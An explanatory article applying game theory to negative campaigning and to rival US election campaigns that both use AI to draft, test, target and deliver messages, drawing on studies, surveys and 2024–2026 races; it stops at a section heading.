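# Rival election campaigns that both use optimized AI messaging: effects on campaign tone, persuasion and turnout

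## The contest between two campaigns and what AI adds to it

Election campaigns reach voters mostly through messages, such as television spots, online ads, emails, texts and doorstep conversations. Since about 2023, campaigns in the United States have used generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, for a growing share of this work. When two rival campaigns both use it, the result depends on how voters react to the messages and how each campaign reacts to the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, provides terms for describing this rivalry.

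### The players, their messages and the vote margin

In the simplest version of the contest, two campaigns, A and B, each back one candidate for the same office. Each chooses the content of its messages. A positive message promotes the campaign's own candidate, an attack message mainly criticizes the opponent, and a contrast message does some of both. A campaign's tone is the share of its messages that criticize the opponent rather than promote its own candidate.

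Real campaigns rely heavily on criticism. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that tracks political advertising, published counts of television ads in the 2024 presidential, Senate and House races from September 1 to Election Day. The counts total about 2.6 million airings, of which 48% were negative, 30% contrast and 22% positive. If contrast ads count as critical, the critical share rises to 78%. Of the ads that candidates sponsored alone, 29% were negative, compared with 71% for outside groups and 97% for party committees. Treating these organizations as a single "campaign A" in a model is a fair simplification, but it hides the fact that a candidate can stay positive on screen while others attack.

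Each campaign wants a better vote margin, meaning its own candidate's votes minus the rival's. Persuasion improves the margin by changing which candidate a person prefers. Mobilization makes a person more likely to vote, and demobilization makes them less likely.

Converting an opponent's voter moves the margin twice as much as keeping that voter at home or bringing out a supporter who would otherwise have skipped the election. Suppose A and B have 500 votes each. If one B voter switches to A, the count becomes 501 to 499, a margin of 2. If that voter stays at home, the count is 500 to 499, and if instead one more A supporter votes, it is 501 to 500, so the margin is 1 in either case. Winning over an undecided voter who would otherwise have chosen at random also moves the expected margin by only 1, because that person's vote would have added nothing to it on average.

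For campaign A the whole effect of a message can go into one line:

change in margin = 2c + m + d − b

Here c is the number of B's voters who switch to A, m is the number of A's supporters who vote only because of the message, and d is the number of B's supporters who stay home because of it. The last term, b, is backlash, the support a sponsor loses because voters dislike its attack or its use of AI. Each A supporter who stays home for either reason adds 1 to b, and each one who switches to B adds 2.

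Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021) give the same arithmetic in *Not by turnout alone* and connect it to strategy. Politicians who believe that elections depend on who shows up will try to mobilize their core supporters or demobilize the other side's, while those who believe that elections depend on switching will court likely voters who are torn. To see which belief fits better, the researchers combined turnout records for 37 million registered voters in six states with precinct results from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. In the average Florida precinct, the Republican margin grew by 37 votes. If everyone had voted for the party they registered with, changes in turnout would account for 12 of those votes. In Pennsylvania, the same calculation gives 3 votes out of 40. Switching explained more of the change than turnout did in four of the six states, but less in Nevada and Georgia. These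 figures are estimates because the secret ballot forces researchers to infer individual choices from precinct totals.

A recent election suggests how much turnout can matter. In November 2025 the Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the New Jersey governorship by more than 14 points, a year after a presidential race in which the state's margin was 6. About a million people who had voted in 2024 did not vote in 2025. Gonzalez Juenke (2026), in *Good to Know*, argues that this uneven drop-off was enough to produce the swing without many voters changing their minds, though he grants that some did. His argument depends on voters registered with neither party, whose numbers fell by nearly 40%, because Republicans and Democrats dropped out at similar rates (16% and 14%). Ballot records do not show whom the missing unaffiliated voters would have chosen, so his explanation is plausible but unproved.

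### Best replies, equilibrium and zero-sum contests

A campaign's best message may depend on what its rival is sending. Formal models were slow to consider this for attacks. When Skaperdas and Grofman (1995) worked out the incentives to attack in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, they wrote that negative campaigning had little or no role in existing models of campaigns.

In an invented example, two evenly matched campaigns, A and B, can each spend their budget on promotion or on attack. Promotion brings out 1,000 of the sponsor's own supporters, which adds 1,000 votes to its margin. An attack converts 300 opposing voters (adding 600) and keeps another 900 at home (adding 900), but it also disgusts 200 of the sponsor's own supporters into staying at home, so the net gain is 600 + 900 − 200 = 1,300. If the effects add up, A's vote margin in each case is as follows.

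| | B promotes | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A promotes** | 0 | −300 |
| **A attacks** | +300 | 0 |

A best reply is the choice that serves a campaign best, given what its rival does. If B promotes, A does better by attacking (a margin of +300 instead of 0). If B attacks, A also does better by attacking (0 instead of −300). The same holds for B. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, and the only one here is for both campaigns to attack. Neither gains from this, since the margin is zero, as it would be if both promoted. But if only one campaign switched to promoting, its margin would fall to −300.

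This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the backlash rose from 200 supporters to 600, an attack would be worth only 900, and promotion would be the best reply for both campaigns. The example also assumes that an attack is equally effective whatever the rival does. If attacks worked better or worse against an opponent who was also attacking, the best reply could change with the rival's choice.

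The table gives only A's margin because B's is always the same figure with the sign reversed. The contest for the margin is therefore zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is true only of the margin. When both sides in the example promote, 2,000 extra people vote; when both attack, 2,200 fewer do, and the margin is zero either way. Both sides can also lose money at once. *Targeted Campaign Competition, Loyal Voters, and Supermajorities*, a working paper on candidates who aim persuasive effort at individual voters, finds that two evenly matched candidates spend, on average, everything that the office is worth to them. It also finds that candidates who want the largest vote share behave differently in equilibrium from candidates who only want a majority. The vote margin is therefore a convenient but imperfect measure of a campaign's goal, since a landslide and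 a narrow win bring the same office.

### The four parts of optimized AI messaging

Optimized AI messaging means campaign messages that AI writes, tests, selects or targets to maximize a measured goal such as votes, clicks or donations. A campaign can use AI for any of these four tasks without the others.

A year before the 2024 election, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, pointed out that the new tools cost little, took almost no training to use and could adapt a message for different groups of voters hundreds or thousands of times a day. They expected campaigns that couldn't afford a big digital staff to benefit most. They also found the writing bland, and when they asked ChatGPT for an ad for a fictional candidate, it invented promises to create local jobs and lower drug prices. Campaign firms adopted the tools despite these flaws. In Schneier on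 Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe how Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to create hundreds of variants of an ad automatically. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claimed that AI had cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third.

Campaigns with hundreds of message variants need testing to find out which ones work. A campaign shows competing versions to small, comparable audiences, records clicks, donations or survey answers, and moves its money to the version that scores best. Software can run this cycle continuously and learn from past campaigns. In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, 80% called the practice ethical and 7% called it unethical. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*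 (2026) reported that some Republican campaigns now try out ads on simulated voters. None of these methods can measure how people actually vote, because the ballot is secret, so campaigns have to rely on substitute measures.

Microtargeting, sending voters different messages based on data about them, is older than generative AI. It was limited by labor, because a campaign that had sorted its voters into fifty groups still needed people to write for each one. Generative AI removes most of that work. Even so, only 22% of the 68 campaign professionals whom Katie Harbath's newsletter Anchor Change surveyed in May 2026 used AI for voter targeting.

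The newest addition is live conversation. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text voters in support of Chris Taylor, who won. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million voters "identified as undecided" received texts and over 10,000 responded, or just under 1%. Convos, the company behind the assistant, had trained it on Taylor's voting history and policy positions, according to the Deseret News. Conversations also let campaigns collect answers from voters, which an ad cannot do. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes campaigns using such bots to find out what each voter wants from a representative, then using the answers to shape later messages. The answers thus provide both data for targeting and ideas for the next round of message variants.

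All four parts of the definition affect the numbers behind the payoff table's entries: how many people a given budget converts, brings out to vote, keeps at home or offends. Nothing in the definition favors attack over promotion. If AI made both equally more effective, each campaign's best reply would stay the same.

### Deepfakes, falsehoods and insults

Public discussion of AI in elections has centered on deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people. Optimized AI messaging can produce deepfakes, but it can also produce plain fundraising emails, and a campaign that airs a single deepfake without testing it has not optimized its messaging. Campaigns can also use synthetic video without attacking anyone. Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden in the 2024 Democratic primaries, relied heavily on AI avatars to promote himself and won American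 Samoa.

An attack message need not be false or insulting. A sober ad about an opponent's voting record is an attack message. The 2026 Senate race in Texas, between the Republican attorney general Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico, shows that falsehood, insult and the use of AI don't always occur together. After winning his nomination in May, Paxton said that Talarico was a vegan and called him "Tofu Talarico". PolitiFact found that the public evidence did not support the claim. The attack was false and mocking, but it involved no AI. Two months earlier, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released a video with AI-generated footage of Talarico reading out posts he had actually written. KEYT reported that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small text in a corner for about three seconds near the start and again as the figure spoke. The Deseret News wrote that the ad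 had no disclosure, which suggests the label was easy to miss.

### AI that voters can see and AI that they cannot

Voters encounter AI directly in synthetic video and chatbots. In a recent Paxton ad, an AI-generated Talarico delivers a selection of his most controversial statements. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the ad combined and repackaged real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, sometimes without their context. Even reluctant candidates are using chatbots. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, calls himself "personally pretty against AI," but his campaign used AI agents to text voters before the November election, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

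Voters can't tell from a message whether a campaign used AI to draft, test or target it. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). That evidence came from campaign finance disclosures, and voters could not have learned it by reading the candidates' emails.

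Campaigns appear to use AI more behind the scenes than in public-facing work. In the Anchor Change survey, 65% of professionals used AI for research and 59% for drafting, while 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. However, *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports from the same survey that 53% used it to generate material for ads. The sample is small, and people who answer an online survey about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

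A chatbot that does not identify itself can pass for a volunteer, and only 12% of the professionals who used AI in voter-facing content told Anchor Change that they always disclosed it. When AI use goes unnoticed, voters cannot punish it and the rival campaign cannot respond to it. Schneier and Sanders recall that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising, and they warn that the most effective uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. Counts of AI-made ads, where Republicans were far ahead in 2026, therefore cover only part of either party's AI use. In the AAPC survey, which covers all work uses, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI every day, up from 44% and 28% a year before.

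## When attacking is a campaign's best reply

Attacking was the best reply in the previous section's payoff table only because of the invented numbers. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have tried to derive such numbers from assumptions about voters. Their predictions about who will attack differ in large part because they disagree about how an attack affects the people who hear it.

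### Why trailing candidates attack more

In Skaperdas and Grofman's model, candidates divide their resources between promotion and attack to maximize their lead. Promotion wins over undecided voters. An attack shrinks the rival's support but also causes backlash among the attacker's own supporters. In a two-candidate race, the front-runner therefore promotes more and attacks less than the opponent.

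A trailing candidate has more reason to attack than a leader, who has more supporters to lose and fewer to take from the opponent. Suppose that 500 voters favor A, 300 favor B and 200 are undecided. An attack drives off 10% of the target's supporters and 4% of the attacker's own, while promotion wins over 10% of the undecided, or 20 votes for either candidate. If A attacks, B loses 30 supporters and A loses 20, a net gain of 10 for A. If B attacks, A loses 50 and B loses 12, a net gain of 38 for B. A therefore does better by promoting and B by attacking. A larger pool of undecided voters would make promotion more attractive to both. With 400 undecided, 375 for A and 225 for B, promotion would gain either candidate 40 votes, while an attack by B would gain less than 30.

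Later accounts of the model differ on what happens to voters an attack drives away. Polborn and Yi (2004), in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning*, say they become undecided, whereas Soubeyran (2005), in *Contest with Attack and Defence*, says they abstain. The difference matters because a candidate can still win over an undecided voter.

*Stay Positive or Go Negative?* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) models a contest that includes undecided voters. Each candidate sends one message in each of two periods. An attack turns a fixed share of the rival's supporters into undecided voters, and undecided voters then split according to how much promotion they remember from each side. Attacking alone therefore wins nothing, because the attacker also has to attract the voters who became undecided.

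If voters remember everything, the model gives a simple rule for a candidate whose rival sends only positive messages. Replacing one of two promotional messages with an attack cuts the candidate's share of the undecided from a half to a quarter. (The loss is this large because, in the model, repeating a promotional message also strengthens the memory of the earlier one.) The attack therefore pays only if it more than doubles the undecided pool:

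share of rival's supporters shaken loose × rival's support > undecided voters

Suppose campaign A has 30% of the electorate, campaign B has 50%, and 20% are undecided. An attack makes half of its target's supporters undecided. A should attack because this would make 25% of the electorate undecided, more than the 20% who already are. Attacking raises A's final share from 40% to 41.25%. B should stay positive because its attack would add only 15%. If B attacked too, A's share would rise to 45%.

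Under the same formulas, both candidates attack when both have large loyal followings and few voters are undecided, and both promote themselves when most voters are undecided. These predictions assume that undecided voters turn out. In an extension where they stay at home, promotion achieves nothing and both candidates attack in both periods. Li and colleagues call that outcome somewhat implausible, but it shows how heavily the predictions depend on what disillusioned supporters do.

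Trailing candidates also have a reason to attack that doesn't depend on the size of each side's following. *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective* (Desposato, 2008) assumes that attacks move voters twice as much as promotion on average but are less predictable, and that candidates want to maximize their chance of winning. A challenger who is far behind therefore has little to lose by attacking, while a leader who is far ahead prefers the more predictable option. In the paper's lopsided example, the challenger attacks, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning by staying positive but only 86% by hitting back. In a close race, a leader under attack does better by hitting back, with a 53% chance of winning compared with 45% for staying positive.

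### What an attack tells voters about its sponsor

A candidate's personal attributes, as well as standing in the polls, can make attacks attractive. In *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning*, Harrington and Hess (1996) model candidates who start from inherited positions on an ideological line. Candidates can promote themselves to look closer to voters, or attack to make the rival look more extreme. Voters also care about personal attributes, and the model predicts that the candidate with the less attractive attributes will run the more negative campaign.

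If both candidates looked equally moderate, voters would choose on personal attributes, and the less appealing candidate would lose. That candidate therefore needs an ideological gap and can open one by making the rival look more extreme, whereas the more appealing candidate gains from closing it. Harrington and Hess illustrated the theory with the 1988 presidential election. Their prediction is based on personal appeal, so it can conflict with one based on polls. An unappealing candidate might lead the race and still have good reason to attack.

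Voters in these models simply respond to messages, but Polborn and Yi asked what a rational voter would conclude from a campaign's choice of message. In their model, each candidate can truthfully reveal either a merit of their own, such as experience or platform, or the quality of the rival's character, but not both. Candidates cannot prove their own integrity, because nobody can document the absence of every possible scandal. Voters know that candidates pick the message that helps them most, so they also draw conclusions about what each candidate left out.

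Suppose, for example, that merit and integrity each run from 0 to 10, that every value is equally likely, and that voters add the two scores. In the model's solution, candidates promote themselves if their own merit plus the rival's integrity is at least 10, and otherwise attack.

Suppose an attack reveals that a rival's integrity is 4. Voters expected 5, so the target loses a point. But voters also infer that the sponsor's merit must be below 6, and they lower their estimate from 5 to 3. The attack hurts its sponsor more than its target, but it may still be the right choice. If the sponsor's true merit is 5, advertising it would have led voters to conclude that the rival's integrity was at least 5, and probably around 7.5. The sponsor would then have trailed by 2.5 points on these two scores instead of 1.

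An attack can improve voters' opinion of its target and still be the candidate's best choice. In Polborn and Yi's model, a candidate with a merit of 2 should attack a rival whose integrity is 6, even though voters had expected only 5, because voters would have put it at about 9 if the candidate had promoted themselves instead. The model accounts for evidence Polborn and Yi cite that voters' opinion of an attack's sponsor almost always falls, while the effect on the target is more ambiguous. It also means that backlash does not prove an attack was a mistake, because the attack has to be compared with what voters would have concluded from a positive message.

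The weakest part of Polborn and Yi's model is its assumption that messages are truthful. They concede that this may not look realistic, but argue that news coverage and the consequences of being caught lying keep campaign messages at least partly informative. The model doesn't cover attacks like Paxton's claim that Talarico was a vegan. Their conclusion that attacks on average help voters choose, because opponents reveal what candidates would rather hide, therefore applies to accurate criticism, not to negative campaigning as a whole.

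### Underdogs with less money

Whether underdogs attack more also depends on what makes them underdogs. Skaperdas and Grofman define the underdog as the candidate with fewer supporters. Soubeyran looks instead at the candidate with less money, and finds that this candidate may attack less than the opponent, both in total and as a share of the budget.

In his model, each side spends a fixed budget on promotion and attack, and an attack cancels part of the rival's promotion. The promotion that remains is a side's effective effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined effective effort. Unit for unit, the stronger side gains more by attacking, while the weaker side gains more by promoting itself. Suppose the stronger side's effective effort is 4 and the weaker side's is 2, so the stronger side has a 67% chance of winning. Adding one unit to its own effort would raise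 this to 71% (5 out of 7), but removing one unit from the rival's would raise it to 80% (4 out of 5). The weaker side would go from 33% to 43% by adding a unit to its own effort, but only to 40% by removing one from the rival's.

This reverses the earlier result because the attacks work differently. An attack that drives off a percentage of the target's supporters is better aimed at a popular rival, while one that removes a fixed amount of effort does proportionally more damage to a weak rival. Neither assumption is obviously right for every kind of message, so a campaign would have to measure which one describes its own attacks.

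With equal budgets, both sides in Soubeyran's main example devote the same share of spending to attacks:

attack share = β / (α + β)

Here α is voters' sensitivity to promotion and β their sensitivity to attack. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each side spends 60% of its budget on attacks. Raising both sensitivities in the same proportion leaves the share unchanged. (The effect of attacks on turnout in this model also depends on these sensitivities.)

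### Is negative campaigning a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe negative campaigning as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If campaigns were like this, both candidates would gain from a truce, but a candidate who stopped attacking first would be worse off.

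This cannot be true of candidates who care only about the vote margin or the chance of winning, because on either measure one candidate's gain is an equal loss for the other.

Desposato's example, by contrast, is a close race in which A starts slightly ahead. Each cell gives A's chance of winning, then B's.

| | B promotes | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A promotes** | 59%, 41% | 45%, 55% |
| **A attacks** | 62%, 38% | 53%, 47% |

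As in the invented table of the previous section, attacking is the best reply for both campaigns. But A does 6 percentage points worse under mutual attack than under mutual promotion, and B does 6 points better, so B would refuse a truce that A would welcome.

The candidates face a prisoner's dilemma only if attacking also makes them lose something besides the vote margin. In the invented example, an attack on a positive rival produces a margin of 300. Suppose the attacker also loses money, reputation or the goodwill needed to govern, and values that loss at 100 votes. Attacking a positive rival is now worth 200, which still beats the 0 from mutual promotion. A candidate under attack gets −300 by staying positive and −100 by attacking back. Both therefore attack and end up at −100, although a truce would have given both 0. This holds only for a limited range of losses. If attacking made a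 candidate lose more than 300, neither would do it.

In party primaries, candidates clearly care about more than beating their immediate opponent. *Positive and Negative Campaigning in Primary and General Elections* (Bernhardt and Ghosh, 2019) models two challengers who compete to face an incumbent. Each most wants to win the office, but would rather see the other challenger win it than the incumbent. An attack in the primary can damage the party's eventual nominee, while the benefits of self-promotion can last into the general election. Primary campaigns should therefore be more positive than general election campaigns, where candidates no longer have this reason to hold back.

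Without such a shared stake, one candidate's loss from mutual attacks is the other's gain. Any other harm falls on people outside the contest, such as donors who pay for messages that cancel each other out. It is less clear whether voters as a group lose, given Polborn and Yi's argument about accurate criticism. Even if they do, the candidates have no reason of their own to agree to a truce.

### When a third candidate benefits

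When there is a third candidate, an attacker doesn't automatically gain the votes its target loses. If the attack also causes backlash, both can lose votes to the third candidate. Skaperdas and Grofman found that in a three-way race no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so any attacks either come from the front-runner or target the front-runner. They also found that a candidate who trails by a large margin stays entirely positive.

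Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, used this idea to explain why American politics is so negative. General elections in the United States usually have two serious candidates, so an attack rarely risks helping a third. To test this explanation, they studied primaries for governor, Senate and House in 2002, 2004 and 2008, because the number of candidates varied between races. They matched television ad records to 343 contests and, for the most part, counted only candidates who won at least 10% of the vote.

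Ads in two-candidate races were more than twice as likely to be negative as ads in larger fields. When the researchers counted any criticism of an opponent as negative, the gap was 23 percentage points. It was about 25 points after they controlled for incumbency, party, type of office, time until the election and the candidate's political experience. A third viable candidate accounted for much of the drop. In races with five or more candidates, purely negative ads almost disappeared.

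Candidates weren't randomly assigned to these races, so something else could have produced both the small fields and the negative ads. For example, a bitter, close contest might scare off other entrants. Gandhi and colleagues found the gap in both close races (28 points) and others (16 points), but it shrank to about 10 points when they compared contests with similar margins of victory. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is much less certain.

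Experiments can isolate the bystander's gain more directly. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, reports one from the 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. One of the two main challengers, Armando Lamberti, let the researchers organize his door-to-door canvassing. His volunteers promoted his ideas in 18 randomly chosen precincts, criticized the incumbent's record in another 18, and did not canvass in the remaining 19.

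The other challenger, who was not involved in the attack, did 3.7 percentage points better in the precincts that heard it than in those that heard the positive message. Lamberti did 0.8 points worse and the incumbent 0.4 points worse, but with only 36 canvassed precincts, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The other challenger's gain is better supported, although its estimated size ranges from 2.7 to 4.5 points depending on the method. Backlash may explain only part of it, because Lamberti finished a distant third and voters who turned against the incumbent may have moved to the challenger with a better chance. In the canvassed precincts, the incumbent was the weaker of Lamberti's two main opponents, so under Skaperdas and Grofman's theory, Lamberti should not have attacked him.

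Galasso and colleagues then invented a town called Castelgufo to remove party loyalty and tactical voting, and showed 2,971 Italian survey respondents campaign videos by actors. The incumbent always gave a positive message. One challenger gave either a positive message, a calm attack on the incumbent, or the same attack delivered with shouting and fists on the table. Some respondents chose between these two candidates, while others could also choose a third, who was always positive.

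| Challenger's video | Challenger's share, two candidates | Challenger's share, three candidates | Bystander's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| Calm attack | 46% | 17.0% | 53.0% |
| Aggressive attack | 32.5% | 14.9% | 54.4% |

In the three-way race, most of the votes the attacking challenger lost went to the candidate not involved in the attack, and the incumbent's share did not change by a statistically significant amount. In the two-way race, the challenger's lost votes could only go to the incumbent, so the attack helped its target. Respondents also thought the challenger who attacked was more extreme and less likely to make a good mayor.

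The experiment is good evidence that backlash can be large and that a bystander can benefit from it, but poor evidence on what attacks achieve in a partisan general election. It therefore doesn't establish that candidates should never attack in a two-candidate race. Castelgufo was designed to have no parties, no history and no real differences between candidates, so respondents had little to judge the challenger by except his conduct. They also had to choose a candidate, so an attack that persuaded the incumbent's supporters to stay at home would have looked like a failure.

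### Who attacks in real campaigns, and when

Desposato describes a 1998 study in which Theilmann and Wilhite gave political consultants hypothetical races and asked whether they would go positive or negative. The consultants said they would attack when behind and promote their own candidate when ahead, as Skaperdas and Grofman's theory predicts. Their answers show that practitioners follow the theory's logic, but don't show that this wins votes.

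Actual advertising fits less closely. Li and colleagues collected data on ten competitive Senate races in 2016. The pattern was clear in Wisconsin, where the Democrat Russ Feingold led in the polls from June to October and stayed mainly positive, while the Republican Ron Johnson ran many attack ads from August on. Across all ten races, though, the difference was small. 47% of the ads of candidates who were behind in a given month were negative, compared with 40% for those who were ahead.

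In a regression on the same data, a less negative tone than the rival's was also associated with higher support, at the usual level of statistical significance. The regression used 80 observations, each covering one candidate in one month. Each observation recorded whether the candidate was more negative than the opponent, so the two entries for a race in a given month largely mirror each other, and the data contain closer to 40 independent comparisons. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

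The effect of money is less clear. Li and colleagues expected trailing candidates to attack more when they were better funded than their rivals, but the estimated effect for these candidates was not distinguishable from zero and pointed toward less negativity. Other research, which Galasso and colleagues review, suggests that candidates with less funding than their rivals are more likely to attack. This evidence therefore gives little support to the possibility, raised in Soubeyran's theory, that a poorer underdog may attack less.

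In primaries the usual pattern can reverse. Mitt Romney was the strong favorite for the Republican nomination in 2012, and he ran far more negative ads than positive ones, while Newt Gingrich, Ron Paul and Rick Santorum together did the opposite. Bernhardt and Ghosh argue that because candidates in a primary share a stake in the general election, a weak candidate who expects to lose the nomination doesn't want to damage the party's best hope. Their explanation fits the case, but Romney was also rich and under pressure from several opponents, which might be a simpler explanation for his attacks.

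Their account of general elections predicts more attack than promotion, because they assume that reputations are easier to damage than to build, but it doesn't match the size of the imbalance in the figures they cite. In their account, once a candidate can afford both, spending on attacks exceeds spending on promotion by a fixed amount whatever the budget, so a very well-funded campaign should be nearly balanced. Yet they report that 85% of Barack Obama's ads and 91% of Mitt Romney's were negative in 2012, as were over 90% of both Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's in 2016. Galasso and colleagues put the 2016 figure for the two campaigns' television ads at only "more than 55%". The two 2016 figures probably differ because the sources classify ads that both promote and criticize in different ways, which makes it risky to compare levels of negativity across sources.

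The evidence on timing is more consistent. Gandhi and colleagues found that ads became more negative as primary day approached. Damore's study of presidential campaigns from 1976 to 1996, which Li and colleagues summarize, found the same for general elections. It is less clear whether close races are more negative. Li and colleagues say Damore found that attacks became more likely as the gap between the candidates widened, but Polborn and Yi cite the same study for the claim that attacks are more common in close races.

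Campaigns may attack late because the effects of messages fade quickly. When Rick Perry ran for re-election as governor of Texas in 2006, a randomized study found that a week of advertising raised his vote share by almost 5 percentage points per 1,000 rating points, a measure of audience exposure. Within a week, the effect had fallen close to zero. If messages fade this quickly, an attack does most damage just before the vote. In Li and colleagues' full model, a candidate who is far behind therefore promotes first and attacks last. A candidate who is only moderately behind attacks first and promotes last, because fresh promotion helps to win over voters whom the attack has turned away from the opponent. Some campaigns also have good reasons to attack early, such as defining an opponent before he can define himself. In 2012, Obama's team did this by attacking Romney well before the election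 as a private equity executive unfriendly to the middle class.

Damore also found that one candidate's attack often triggered another in reply. Anger could explain this, but attacking back can also be a sound strategy. Suppose that, in the perfect-memory version of Li and colleagues' model, one candidate has 20% support, the rival has 50% and 30% of voters are undecided, and that an attack makes half of its target's supporters undecided. If the rival stays positive, the weaker candidate gets 35% of the vote by only promoting and 33.75% by including an attack. If the rival attacks, those shares become 40% and 42.5%. The weaker candidate's best reply is therefore to promote until the rival attacks, and then to attack back. The leader in this example has no reason to attack first, but an outside group acting on the leader's behalf might do so anyway.

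## What happens when both campaigns adopt the same AI tools

Theories of negative campaigning usually treat a campaign's tools as fixed. A new tool can change how many votes an attack or a promotional message wins, and therefore which tone works best for the campaign that has it. If both campaigns have the tool, the vote margin may not change, even though voters receive very different messages than before.

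### A worked model of tone

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from a real election. Two campaigns, A and B, each have a budget of 1 and split it between positive messages, p, and attacks, a. Each campaign's messages improve its own margin by

gain = β√p + α√a

Here β is the effectiveness of positive messages, and α is the effectiveness of attacks minus any backlash. In Soubeyran's formula, these two letters are swapped. A's vote margin is A's gain minus B's. One unit could stand for 10,000 votes.

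The square roots represent diminishing returns: a quarter of the budget spent on attacks achieves half as much as the whole budget would. A campaign therefore does best with a mixture, in which the last dollar spent on attacks earns as much as the last dollar spent on promotion:

α / (2√a) = β / (2√p)

Since p = 1 − a, this gives

best attack share = α² / (α² + β²)

and the campaign's gain at that split is √(α² + β²). The table shows what happens when an AI tool makes one or both kinds of message 1.5 times as effective.

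| Effect of the AI tool | Best attack share | Gain of a campaign that has it | Margin if only one campaign has it | Margin if both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% | 1.41 | – | 0 |
| Improves both kinds of message | 50% | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Improves attacks only | 69% | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Improves positive messages only | 31% | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0 |

Tone depends only on the ratio of α to β, so a tool that improves everything equally does not change tone, even though it is the most valuable tool in the table. AI makes campaigns more negative only if it helps attacks more than it helps promotion.

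The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. If the square roots were replaced by powers of 3/4, so that returns diminished more slowly, the attack-only tool would raise the attack share to 84%. With powers of 1/4, returns would diminish faster and the share would reach only 63%.

The incentive to change tone is also weak. A campaign that acquires the attack tool but still spends half its budget on promotion gains 1.77, compared with 1.80 at the best split. About nine-tenths of the advantage comes from making better attacks and one-tenth from making more of them. A candidate who dislikes attacking, or who fears some backlash not included in α, would lose little by keeping the old tone.

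When both campaigns use tools of equal power (symmetric adoption), the margin is zero in every row. The tools don't have to be identical. If A had the attack tool and B the promotion tool, both would gain 1.80 and the margin would still be zero, although 69% of A's messages and 31% of B's would be attacks.

### The decision to adopt

Suppose now that a campaign loses 0.2 by using the attack tool, in the same units as the vote margin. The loss could be money, staff time or damage to the candidate's reputation. Each cell gives A's margin minus any such loss, then the same figure for B.

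| | B declines | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | 0, 0 | −0.39, +0.19 |
| **A adopts** | +0.19, −0.39 | −0.20, −0.20 |

A does better by adopting whether B declines (0.19 instead of 0) or adopts (−0.20 instead of −0.39). The same is true of B, so both adopt, and each pays for the tools without gaining on the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises at any cost between zero and √3.25 − √2, or about 0.39. Above that, neither campaign adopts.

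Some AI tools save campaigns more than they cost to use. Faster drafting of fundraising emails may be one example. When both campaigns adopt such a tool, both benefit, even though the margin between them stays at zero. The dilemma applies to tools that a campaign would not want if its rival did without them.

Two campaigns could agree not to adopt AI tools, but neither could easily check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because most AI use can't be seen from outside the campaign.

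Identical parties with equal costs never settle with only one of them adopting. The first to adopt gains 0.39 by getting ahead, and the other then gains 0.39 by catching up. If adopting is worth the cost for one, it is worth it for both. (At a cost of exactly 0.39 they would be indifferent.)

This result doesn't depend on the square roots. Let g be the margin by which a lone adopter of any tool would win. The rival's margin is then −g, and adopting the same tool would bring it back to zero, a gain of g. The argument requires only that the contest is zero-sum and that identical parties tie when they make identical choices. It also holds if campaigns care about their chance of winning instead of the margin. A lasting gap in adoption must therefore come from some difference between the parties or from a cost that is higher for whoever adopts second. One of these would have to explain why Republicans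 made far more AI-generated advertising than Democrats in the 2026 midterms.

Less visible uses of AI are split more evenly between the parties. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. They also scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). After adjustment for office, funding, incumbency and state law, Republicans scored 0.003 higher than Democrats, a relative difference of about 5%.

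Such a small gap between the parties doesn't mean that both candidates in each race had adopted AI tools. If only the Republican used them in one district and only the Democrat in the next, the party averages would look just as balanced. The study did find a difference between the two sides of a race, with incumbents scoring about 20% lower than challengers. The study covers only what candidates published. Of 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no content that the software flagged, probably in part because many of the tools were for outreach and logistics.

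The same study shows how hard it would be to police a pact. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one statement disclosing AI use across all the campaign websites, and none in a sample of 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged.

### Replies, unequal budgets and volume

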